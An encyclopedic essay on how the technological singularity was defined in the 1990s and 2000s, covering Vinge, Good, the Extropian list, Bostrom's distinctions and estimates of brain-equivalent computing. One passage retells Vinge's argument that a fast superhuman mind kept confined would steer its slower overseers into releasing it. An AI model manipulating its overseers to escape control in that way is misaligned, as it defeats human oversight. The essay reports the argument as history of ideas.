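# The technological singularity as a definable event: the thresholds proposed in the 1990s and early 2000s

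## Where the word came from and who argued over it

The technological singularity is a proposed transition after which technology changes human affairs so much that they no longer follow past patterns. Many futurists of the 1990s and early 2000s expected it within a few decades, but they disagreed about which event the word named. Some meant the first intelligence greater than any human's, whether in a machine, a network or an enhanced person. Others meant computers with the raw processing power of a human brain, machines that build copies of themselves atom by atom, minds copied into computers, or medicine that extends life expectancy by more than a year every year. A few meant a special point on a growth curve, or the limit of what anyone can predict. Several of these could happen without the rest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a history of such forecasts, cites a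 count of at least nine overlapping theories of the singularity.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word entered the subject through a memorial article that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician and computer pioneer, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. That sentence is the only record of the conversation. Ulam paraphrased what was said, gave no date, and left it unclear which of the two men had used the word.

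The sentence is about the acceleration of technology in general and of changes in the way people live, not about thinking machines. The American historian Henry Adams had reasoned in much the same way half a century earlier. As Fisher and Severini recount, he started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, generalised it into a "Law of Acceleration", and predicted in 1909 that the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

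The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and did not use the word "singularity". The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good thought the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

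Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, linked the word to superhuman machines. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he remembered first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a 900-word column for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The column predicted that people would soon create "intelligences greater than our own", and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge was partly complaining as a novelist that, if the prediction was right, nobody could write a realistic story about an interstellar future. An author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a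 nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

The disagreement over which event the word names goes back to its earliest uses. When Vinge later found the von Neumann passage, he decided that it described a different event from his own. He read von Neumann as expecting progress itself to become so advanced that people could no longer know what was going on. Vinge thought the fundamental reason would be that technology had created something smarter than a human, and in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* he dismissed acceleration without superhuman minds as a mere "glut of technical riches".

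### Two images in one word

Some of the trouble comes from the metaphor. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well-behaved, and the usual example is a point where it becomes infinite. Take the function 1/(T − t), where t is time in years and T is a fixed date. Its value is 1 a year before T, 10 a tenth of a year before, and 100 a hundredth of a year before. At T, it has no finite value.

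An exponential curve, by contrast, has a finite value on every date. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which contains no mathematical singularity. Doubling can reach infinity by a finite date only if the doubling time shrinks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on artificial intelligence, described how that might happen in a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, which he reposted in *Re* (2001). He supposed that computing speed doubles every two years, and that the researchers who double it are themselves programs running on the computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes a year, then six months, then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit inside four years. Yudkowsky described this as half-serious speculation.

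The other image comes from physics. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, models of a black hole squeeze its whole mass into an infinitesimal volume, where gravity approaches infinity and the equations stop giving useful results. Most physicists take that infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies. The Long Now Foundation's account of the metaphor quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future" would break down there.

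Vinge intended this sense. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, included in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, he said he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 1998 he described the singularity more mildly, as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. He denied that anything becomes infinite, and thought the word's suggestion of infinity was probably its greatest weakness.

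The difference affects what to look for. If the singularity is a point where a curve becomes infinite, a forecaster can fit an equation to data and read off the date T without knowing what will happen then, and no new kind of mind has to appear. If it is a point where a model fails, the growth curve alone cannot settle the date, because the failure depends on whose model it is and what breaks it. Superhuman intelligence could break a model, but so could a large asteroid, which nobody would call a singularity. The black-hole image therefore needs a specified cause, which for Vinge was superhuman intelligence.

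People confused these images with one another. According to Yudkowsky, once Vinge had named the event, others began calculating its date. They compared computer power with estimates for the brain, or asked when materials science would reach the level of single atoms. Some noticed that world population fitted a curve that becomes infinite in 2029. Because this was a futuristic graph with an infinity in it, readers easily mistook it for Vinge's idea, though it had nothing to do with intelligence.

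Technology executives have since used the event horizon of a black hole as a variant of the metaphor. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Elon Musk as saying in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that June that it was already "past the event horizon". The event horizon surrounds the singularity and is the boundary from inside which nothing can escape. An astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it. The metaphor describes a point of no return, which need not be either an infinity or a limit to prediction.

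### The Extropians

Most of the people who tried to define the word in the 1990s knew one another from the same mailing list. Max More, a philosophy student from Bristol who had moved to Los Angeles, and his friend Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The title was meant as the opposite of entropy. They printed fifty copies, according to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000). The Extropy Institute followed in 1990, according to *The Subculture*, and the e-mail list in 1991. Max More later recalled in the newsletter Roots of Progress that two graduate students with no money started the institute.

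The Extropians wanted to use technology to escape ageing, death and the limits of the human brain, and most of them were also radical libertarians. In *The Tomorrow People*, an amused report for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) counted only about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list, among them programmers, philosophy graduates and scientists.

They used three terms in nearly everything they wrote. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The group often used the name for the matching rise in computing power per dollar. Nanotechnology, as they used the word, meant building objects atom by atom with molecular machines that could also copy themselves. Uploading means copying the working structure of a particular brain into a computer, so that the mind runs there.

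A small circle did most of the defining, partly because it treated as a single subject what universities divided among departments. More's notice to the list, *Extropy Institute information* (1997), advertised a magazine that covered anti-ageing treatments, machine intelligence, molecular computers and electronic money. Its contributors had their own specialities. Goertzel describes Hans Moravec as the robotics man, More as the advocate of life extension, and Yudkowsky as the one who thought a machine smarter than people should come first and solve the other problems. When the group took up Vinge's word, almost every speciality already had a candidate event. The group's economists, especially Robin Hanson, asked how these developments would affect growth rates. Its novelists and novel-readers drew on Vinge's fiction as much as on his essays.

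The medium also helped, because anyone could join the list and answer anyone else the same evening. A surviving archive holds about 256,000 messages from some twenty years, and *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes it searchable. Even the group's own list of frequently asked questions gave two quite different definitions of the singularity. The version by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, defined it as the time when progress is fastest, "singular" only because it happens once, and then gave Vinge's definition in the next paragraph.

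Most of these people also hoped that the transition would come, which is a poor basis for predicting when it would. Vinge himself suspected that he had entered the subject because he wanted logic and technology to lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs".

### The 1998 discussion

In his introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998), then at Berkeley, complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He therefore focused the discussion on the writings of Vinge, the person most associated with the word.

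He invited 34 people to comment, in up to 1,500 words each according to *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), his announcement of 17 August. Thirteen did, Hanson among them:

- the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick
- the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More
- the physicist Michael Nielsen
- Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Yudkowsky, most of them regulars of the futurist lists

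The invitees also included Good, who conceived the idea of an intelligence explosion, as well as Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and Eric Drexler, the chief advocate of nanotechnology and leading theorist of molecular machines. None of them sent a comment, so they are not among the thirteen.

Vinge answered each commenter. Open debate on the Extropians list began on 6 September and lasted two weeks. *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (1998) arranged for Vinge and the commenters to receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line, although Vinge had warned that his teaching might make him slow to reply. Hanson afterwards published fifteen selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). By then, he and Vinge had politely disagreed over what the discussion had been about.

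### What makes an event characterisable

An event is definable if observers could agree on whether and when it happened. This requires a stated criterion, someone able to tell whether it has been met, and a date. A threshold for the singularity also requires a claimed link between the event and the upheaval that is supposed to follow.

The first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction meets all four conditions. The criterion was that each fission should lead, on average, to at least one more. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago watched the neutron counters climb on the afternoon of 2 December 1942. Physicists had also explained beforehand that success would matter because a working reactor could produce plutonium for bombs. The Industrial Revolution changed far more, but it has no identifiable starting day.

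Altman announced that AI had passed the event horizon, but he gave no criterion definite enough for a system to fail. Klainerman gave one, that a system must be able to improve itself without human help, and denied that AI had met it. Someone with a looser definition of the event horizon could accept all of Klainerman's evidence and still agree with Altman.

Vinge's own posts show why the need for an observer is not trivial. In the selection by Finney and colleagues, he listed among the possible outcomes a singularity that does not happen "or is not recognizable". He also recalled a 1982 AI conference where a man in the audience said that one version of the singularity, in which human society and its machines together make up the superhuman being, had happened centuries ago. If one competent observer puts an event in the future and another puts it before the steam engine, they are not applying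 the same criterion.

A useful threshold lets people forecast when the event will happen and later record when it did. The forecast can be wrong, as long as people can later compare it with the day, or at least the year, the event took place.

The link between a threshold and its consequences is the easiest condition to forget. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a match that ended on 11 May 1997. The criterion was exact, the public was watching and the date is undisputed, yet human affairs went on much as before. Anyone who proposes a threshold therefore has to explain in advance why crossing it would change what happens next.

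## The first intelligence greater than human

Vinge gave his idea its standard form in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium at the end of March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) puts the threshold at the moment when technology first creates an entity with greater than human intelligence. Vinge also forecast when this would happen, how fast events would move afterward and whether people would survive, but his definition does not depend on those forecasts being right.

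### Four routes and a date

Good had imagined a machine. Vinge thought a superhuman mind could arrive in any of four ways:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would reasonably count as superhuman.
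- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge was more confident because there were four routes, and an obstacle on one would leave the others open. That reasoning holds only if the obstacles are independent, and these were not. Machines, networks and interfaces all needed better computer hardware. In the notes he added in 2003 to the reprinted essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge said that the biological route indirectly needed it too. If chips had stopped improving in 1995, all four routes would probably have stalled.

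Vinge thought networks and interfaces were a much easier road than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind and engineers would only have to build on it. He thought the internet might get there first. He also remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. This fits awkwardly with his estimate that the event was at least twelve years away. If a human-computer team counts, and if intelligence is what the tests measure, the event had already happened by 1993. Vinge obviously meant more than that, but he did not say how close the interface had to be or by how much the team had to outdo an unaided person.

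The power of computer hardware had followed a steady curve for decades, and Vinge extrapolated it to conclude that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable. He did not expect governments to prevent the event, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban would only let someone else achieve it first.

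### Why he expected it to be fast

Vinge's case for speed rests on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but mostly no faster than natural selection allows, because a new design is tested only by whether the animal lives or dies. People can imagine the results of an action and reject bad ideas without dying of them, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals. It could also create a more intelligent successor in still less time. Developments that people expected in a million years, if ever, might come in the next century, and the world might be unrecognisable a month or two, or a day or two, after the event.

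The analogy makes it plausible that a better way of testing ideas speeds up progress, but it does not supply a rate. Hanson criticized the posts by Finney and colleagues for this gap. He wrote that two facts are hard to explain if progress depends on the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Progress sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years, while human brains ran at the same speed. Computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century, but the rate of progress hardly changed.

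Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that there might be a threshold. Computers, he said, still supplied a trivial share of the world's total thinking, and their effect would show only once they supplied most of it, perhaps in a few decades. Hanson answered that the economy would then double about every two years, at the pace of computer hardware. That would be astonishing by historical standards, but he was not sure it was fast enough to count as Vinge's singularity. Sullivan added that the feedback loop was already running, since engineers used each generation of chips to design the next. It had produced exponential growth, and he saw no reason for that growth to become explosive.

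Later defenses of the singularity had the same weakness. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) examined a modern version in which self-improving artificial agents quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and concluded that its assumptions about growth lacked support. This version claims much more than Vinge's threshold, because it also requires rapid growth and a huge margin over human intelligence. Someone could therefore accept all of Thorstad's criticism and still expect a machine to pass human intelligence by 2030.

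### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two ways of being more intelligent than a person. The first, which he called weakly superhuman, is a human-like mind that only runs faster. He introduced it while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely confined. His example was a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a subjective year for the prisoner takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge argued that, over some years of subjective time, the prisoner would surely think of helpful advice that happened to bring about their release.

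Strong superhumanity means a mind that is qualitatively better than a human one. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time would produce a single human insight unless it were also rewired. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and might copy, merge and divide parts of themselves.

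It is unclear whether a very fast but otherwise ordinary mind meets Vinge's criterion. It would beat everyone on any timed test but, without a time limit, would do no better than the person it resembles. Vinge wrote in 1998 that fast copies of human minds would not become much greater within themselves, but that to the outside world a form of superhumanity would exist. That is reasonable, but the essay does not say how fast a mind must be to cross the threshold. A mind twice as fast as the quickest living person is technically superhuman but would hardly disturb anyone, while one a million times faster might. Max More doubted that even great speed would bring a sudden change.

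Bostrom later distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, describes them as speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Speed superintelligence is what Vinge called weak superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, but it need not be better or faster at the things people can do, so it could be worse than an ordinary office worker at most of that worker's job.

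### Bostrom's three claims and Vinge's two points

In Bostrom's comment for the 1998 discussion, he complained that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, used "the singularity" for at least three separate things. He gave each a name:

- *Verticality* is a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- *Superintelligence* is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
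- *Unpredictability* is a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

None of the three claims, Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability, guarantees the others. A cheap new source of energy might speed up progress without any new kind of mind, and a superhuman machine might be so expensive to run that progress barely quickened. Vinge seemed to believe all three, and Bostrom asked which belonged to the definition. If Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability failed, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past one another. The answer also affects when a singularity would be dated, because the three could come true decades apart.

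Vinge replied that Verticality was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. On 16 September, in the posts by Finney and colleagues, he reduced his position to two points. The first was that superhuman intelligence looked like a plausible eventuality if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

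This version drops speed and makes Unpredictability partial rather than total. The singularity has therefore happened in Bostrom's case, where a superhuman mind appears and people can still predict a fair amount. If the resulting progress turns out to be no harder to understand than the steam engine, Vinge's first point holds but his second does not. His 1993 remark that superhumanity was the essence of the singularity suggests that he would still have to count the event as one, and admit that he had misjudged its consequences.

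Hanson gave up at this point, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis to support it. Hanson wrote that Vinge seemed to mean just that big changes would come when we get superhumans, and that his dramatic opinions about dates and speed were separate from the concept and undefended. This is a fair criticism of a theory, but a definition that claims so little is better for naming an event, because there is less to disagree about. A list member who signed himself den Otter made this point the same day, in reply to someone who thought the singularity would always lie in the future, like a horizon. He wrote that if the word means the emergence of superintelligence, it refers to a real event at a fixed time, which makes the definition more useful.

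In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge refined the definition again, describing the change as the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses "present-day humans". This wording sets a fixed standard, the people of 2005. If machines were instead compared with the best living human, the standard would rise as people enhanced themselves, and machines might never surpass it.

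### What he said to watch for

For planning purposes, Vinge distinguished three possible outcomes. In the first, the singularity does not happen, or nobody recognises it. In the second, it comes as a hard takeoff, which in his 2003 notes meant a transition to superhuman control in a few hundred hours. In the third, it comes as a soft takeoff, over decades or perhaps more than a century.

He also ranked the scenarios by likelihood, though he called the exercise foolish. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff arising from fine-grained distributed systems, which are networks of very many small processors working together. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Enhanced people tied for third with the gentle scenario in which society and its machines together form the superhuman being.

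Vinge expressed the worry about software as a formula, which he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law and did not mean entirely seriously. According to the formula, the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, or E = k log H. If H rises from a million units to a million million, the hardware becomes a million times better, but log H (to base 10) goes from 6 to 12, so the software becomes only twice as good. Hardware could then improve enormously without ever producing an intelligence greater than human.

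Since either future was possible, Vinge listed symptoms that would tell them apart. On the way to a singularity, automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs until the long-predicted true technological unemployment arrived. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster; in his experience, the lag had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months. The most effective research organisations would stop running short of scientists and engineers. Above all, he told people to watch how programmers built large systems. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if they went on specifying every step, but he thought a singularity was likely if they turned to biological methods and grew or taught their systems.

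That last symptom has appeared. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI in his newsletter *Import AI 458* as "more grown than made", and gives this as a reason people do not fully understand it. Developers train the large models on data instead of writing out their rules. This is good evidence against the particular failure that Vinge feared most. It cannot be used to date the event, because such a symptom develops gradually and beforehand. Vinge expected the moment to surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they had only been adjusting some parameters.

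### Why long life and nanotechnology do not count

Most of the other thresholds that the Extropians discussed fail Vinge's test, and a scale of Yudkowsky's shows how far below it some of them placed these things. His Future Shock Levels sort people by the technologies they can contemplate without being impressed, frightened or blindly enthusiastic. Nanotechnology Now, a news site, gives the following summary:

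| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | Modern technology and the present-day world |
| 1 | Virtual reality, an economy based on e-commerce |
| 2 | Interstellar travel, medical immortality, genetic engineering |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI |
| 4 | The singularity |

Yudkowsky placed medical immortality two levels below the singularity, alongside starships. He placed nanotechnology and AI that merely equals a human one level below it, so for him the important line ran between equal and greater intelligence. Vinge drew the line there because people who lived forever with their present minds would remain limited to what he called the original blueprint. He thought that after a few thousand years such a person would be more like a repeating tape loop.

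The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* says that the scale measures which technologies a person can face with "calm acceptance" and does not endorse any level as correct, so the scale is not evidence that its ranking is right. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* argues further that the levels arise because people imagine one future instead of many. An ignorant futurist might give four exotic technologies, among them molecular manufacturing and perpetual motion, a 20% chance each, while a better-informed one gives molecular manufacturing 70% and the rest 8% or less. Averaged over many possible futures, their expectations may be about equally radical. But if each makes a single forecast, the first predicts none of the technologies and the second predicts molecular manufacturing, so the second seems to be at a higher level. The scale does accurately record how this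 circle used the term "singularity", since a person could expect to live for ever in a world of molecular factories and still not be expecting the singularity.

### Companies as superhuman minds

Sullivan thought the criterion was too broad. In a post of 13 September 1998 entitled "been there, done that", he observed that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, though companies make both. Thirty years earlier, a huge organisation had formed out of the American economy, sent people to the Moon and dissolved again. A chief executive has only a human consciousness but bases decisions on more prior thinking than one person could do. He argued that if superhuman intelligence means the ability to produce things that no individual mind can grasp, then language, money, writing and law had already brought about the singularity.

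Vinge could not dismiss this objection by requiring a single mind in a single body, because one of his own routes to greater-than-human intelligence was a network together with its users. In 1993 he had credited the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, with keeping the world's computers running. Requiring that technology create the entity does not help much either, since writing is a technology.

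A better reply, using Bostrom's later distinction, is that companies are collective superintelligences, whose advantage is confined to work that divides into parts. A large organisation can design an airliner because different teams can work on the wing and the undercarriage. When a problem depends on one difficult thought, the organisation is roughly as good as the best person in it. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move.

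This saves the criterion but weakens it. Companies will use any new machine, so a mind that beats every individual may still be no match for a large research laboratory. If the threshold is meant to mark when something other than people starts to drive progress, the machine should be compared with organised groups, which are much harder to beat. Clark made the same distinction in May 2026, when he judged AI to be smarter and more capable than most people as individuals, and on the way to being more capable than all of them in aggregate.

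### AI in December 2026

In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. On this problem, the AI and the people who used it surpassed every mathematician of that period. Vinge's criteria include human-computer combinations, so it does not matter how much of the credit belongs to the people.

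Although the most capable systems can help settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics, they still fall short of a competent freelancer on most ordinary jobs. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best published score.

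Neither result settles the matter alone. The proof may look like quality superintelligence, but a proof is something that mathematicians can in principle follow step by step, and Vinge's dog could never follow a human insight at any speed. The freelance score, for its part, compares one system with a different specialist on each project. No single person could match them all, so a score of 41.3% is compatible with being more versatile than anyone alive. Whether AI has passed the threshold depends on how one reads three words:

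| What "greater than human" requires | State in December 2026 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Beating everyone at one demanding task | Met by 1997, in chess | Little followed |
| Being more capable than most individuals | Met, in Clark's judgement | "Most" falls short of "any", and nobody has agreed on the tasks |
| Far surpassing any person in every intellectual activity, as Good required | Not met | One stubborn weakness could delay it for years |
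| Surpassing all people together | Not met | The upheaval might come first |

The criterion treats intelligence as a single quantity that passes the human level once. If there are instead many abilities, and machines pass the best human at each on a different date, then they first exceed humans in some respect on the earliest date and in every respect on the latest. Machines passed the best human at chess in 1997 but had not done so at ordinary freelance work by 2026, so the two dates are at least 29 years apart, which is longer than the 25 years of Vinge's forecast window (2005 to 2030). The event came before that window if one ability is enough, but under Good's definition, which requires all of them, it could still occur in the four years that remain. Facts about the machines can't settle which reading Vinge should have chosen.

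The threshold could instead be defined by one ability, designing machines. Good's argument requires only a machine that is better than people at this, whatever else it can do. This is probably the best way to defend the threshold, since it keeps the claimed link between the event and the upheaval, and it is close to Klainerman's test of unaided self-improvement. But design also involves many abilities, and people can hand these over to machines one at a time, as chip designers have been doing for decades.

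How much this matters depends on how fast the takeoff is. If the remaining abilities all arrive within a few hundred hours, every reading except the loosest gives nearly the same date. If they arrive over twenty years, observers could agree about every test result and still put the event in different decades. Vinge's criterion therefore identifies a specific moment only if the transition is fast, although he removed speed from the definition in 1998.

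## Computers as powerful as the human brain

Nobody has agreed on how to rank intelligence, but engineers can measure a computer's speed, so many futurists tied the singularity to brain-equivalent hardware, meaning a computer whose raw processing rate matches an estimate for the human brain. To predict the date, a forecaster needs only the brain's rate, the rate of present computers and the time their power takes to double. This threshold is less exact than it sounds beside Vinge's. Estimates of the brain's rate ranged over a factor of ten million, and forecasters disagreed about which computer had to reach the threshold, at what price, and how many brains it had to match.

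### The calculation in the Extropian FAQ

Krieger and colleagues gave the brain 10¹¹ neurons (a hundred billion), each with 1,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. They assumed that each synapse could carry up to 1,000 signals a second. If every signal counts as one bit, the brain handles

10¹¹ × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10¹⁷ bits per second.

A typical chip of 1998 ran at 300 million cycles a second and handled 64 bits in each cycle, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits per second. A hundred complete PCs cost about as much as hiring one engineer, and together they handled roughly 2 × 10¹² bits per second. The brain's capacity was 50,000 times greater. Computing power per dollar had doubled about every two years since the 1940s. At that rate, sixteen doublings would take 32 years and multiply it by about 65,000, more than closing the gap by 2030.

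Yet the same FAQ puts the "near edge" of the singularity at about 2035. The surviving copy was last updated in 2011 and contains material added after 1998, such as a mention of clock speeds levelling off at about 5 GHz, but the 2035 date is older than the 1998 figures. In October 1997 Yudkowsky recalled that Moravec had calculated it in about 1980. Finney replied that Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* gave different dates, before 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer and 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer. By March 2000 Yudkowsky was describing 2035 as the most famous projection of all and as obsolete "on both counts", the hardware trend and the brain estimate. The FAQ probably repeats a date that was already in circulation alongside newer numbers.

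The engineer's salary affects the result more than it appears to. If one PC has to match the brain, instead of a hundred, the gap is a factor of about five million and the date moves to about 2043. The result also depends on the assumed firing rate. Neurons seldom fire 1,000 times a second, and using an average of 100 would bring the date forward by between six and seven years.

### Ways to measure a brain

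Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also counted signals and arrived at about 10¹⁷ operations per second. He assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron, an average of 100 signals a second and five bits per signal. These inputs differ from the FAQ's, so the agreement is partly luck. Bostrom treated the figure as an upper bound because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so counting each neuron's signals separately overstates how much the brain computes.

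Moravec avoided this problem by asking how many computer instructions it would take to do the same job as a piece of nervous tissue. He chose the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and programs in his own field, robot vision, did similar work. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

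Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the human brain's computing power. Deep Blue's specialised chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if Deep Blue had needed only a tenth as much computing power, one three-hundredth would also have seemed plausible.

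Moravec's figure had risen over the years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in 1974 he had compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got about 10¹². He hoped that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach this in ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10¹⁴. This tenfold increase should have delayed the cheap machine by nearly seven years at the old pace, but he still expected it by about 2030 because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster.

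In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle took another approach, estimating how many signals the brain has enough energy to send. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI*, he assumed a supply of 10 watts. A nerve signal uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules each time it jumps from one gap in the fibre's insulation to the next, so 10 watts is enough for 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. From this he derived a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations. The method sets an upper limit on signalling without requiring knowledge of how neurons encode information, but for the same reason it cannot show how much of the signalling is useful.

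The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularize such calculations. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he collected estimates of the whole brain's computing power based on the retina, the hearing system and the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. They ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and he adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He thought that copying a particular person's mind might require simulating individual neurons in detail, which would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second. He regarded the agreement between the regional estimates as corroboration, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because each estimate extrapolates from a small region whose function was already understood, and the rest of the brain may work differently.

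Later work has narrowed the range somewhat. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and compared four methods of estimating the computing power needed. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software.

All these figures count arithmetic, but large computers often spend their time waiting for data. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares communication, measured by how many links in a network a machine can follow each second. A machine could match the brain on one measure but not the other. The paper puts the brain at between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links a second, up to ten times what the supercomputers of the time could manage.

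### Four events with different dates

Even people who agreed about the brain's speed could be waiting for different events:

| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches one brain | 2004 to 2008 for 10¹⁴, or about 2015 to 2024 for 10¹⁷ (Bostrom) |
| A $1,000 machine matches one brain | The 2020s for 10¹⁴ (Moravec); about 2020 for 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) |
| Computers together match all human brains | Early 2030s (Kurzweil) |
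| One year's new computing is a billion times more powerful than all human brains | 2045 (Kurzweil) |

Moravec did not expect much from the first computers as powerful as the brain. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's power, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He asked why anyone would use one to imitate a single person when millions of real people were available much more cheaply. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Bostrom also expected a delay of up to ten years between the first sufficiently powerful supercomputer and AI researchers having one to experiment with.

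The predicted date depends on the price chosen for the computing power. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2020. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* moved the date to 2023. *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004), a post on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way, listed the essay's other milestones: the power of one brain for one cent in 2037, that of the whole human race for $1,000 in 2049, and that of the human race for one cent in 2059. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the trend for personal computers pointed to 2025 for one brain's power at $1,000, but that specialised chips and idle computers on the internet should bring this forward to about 2020.

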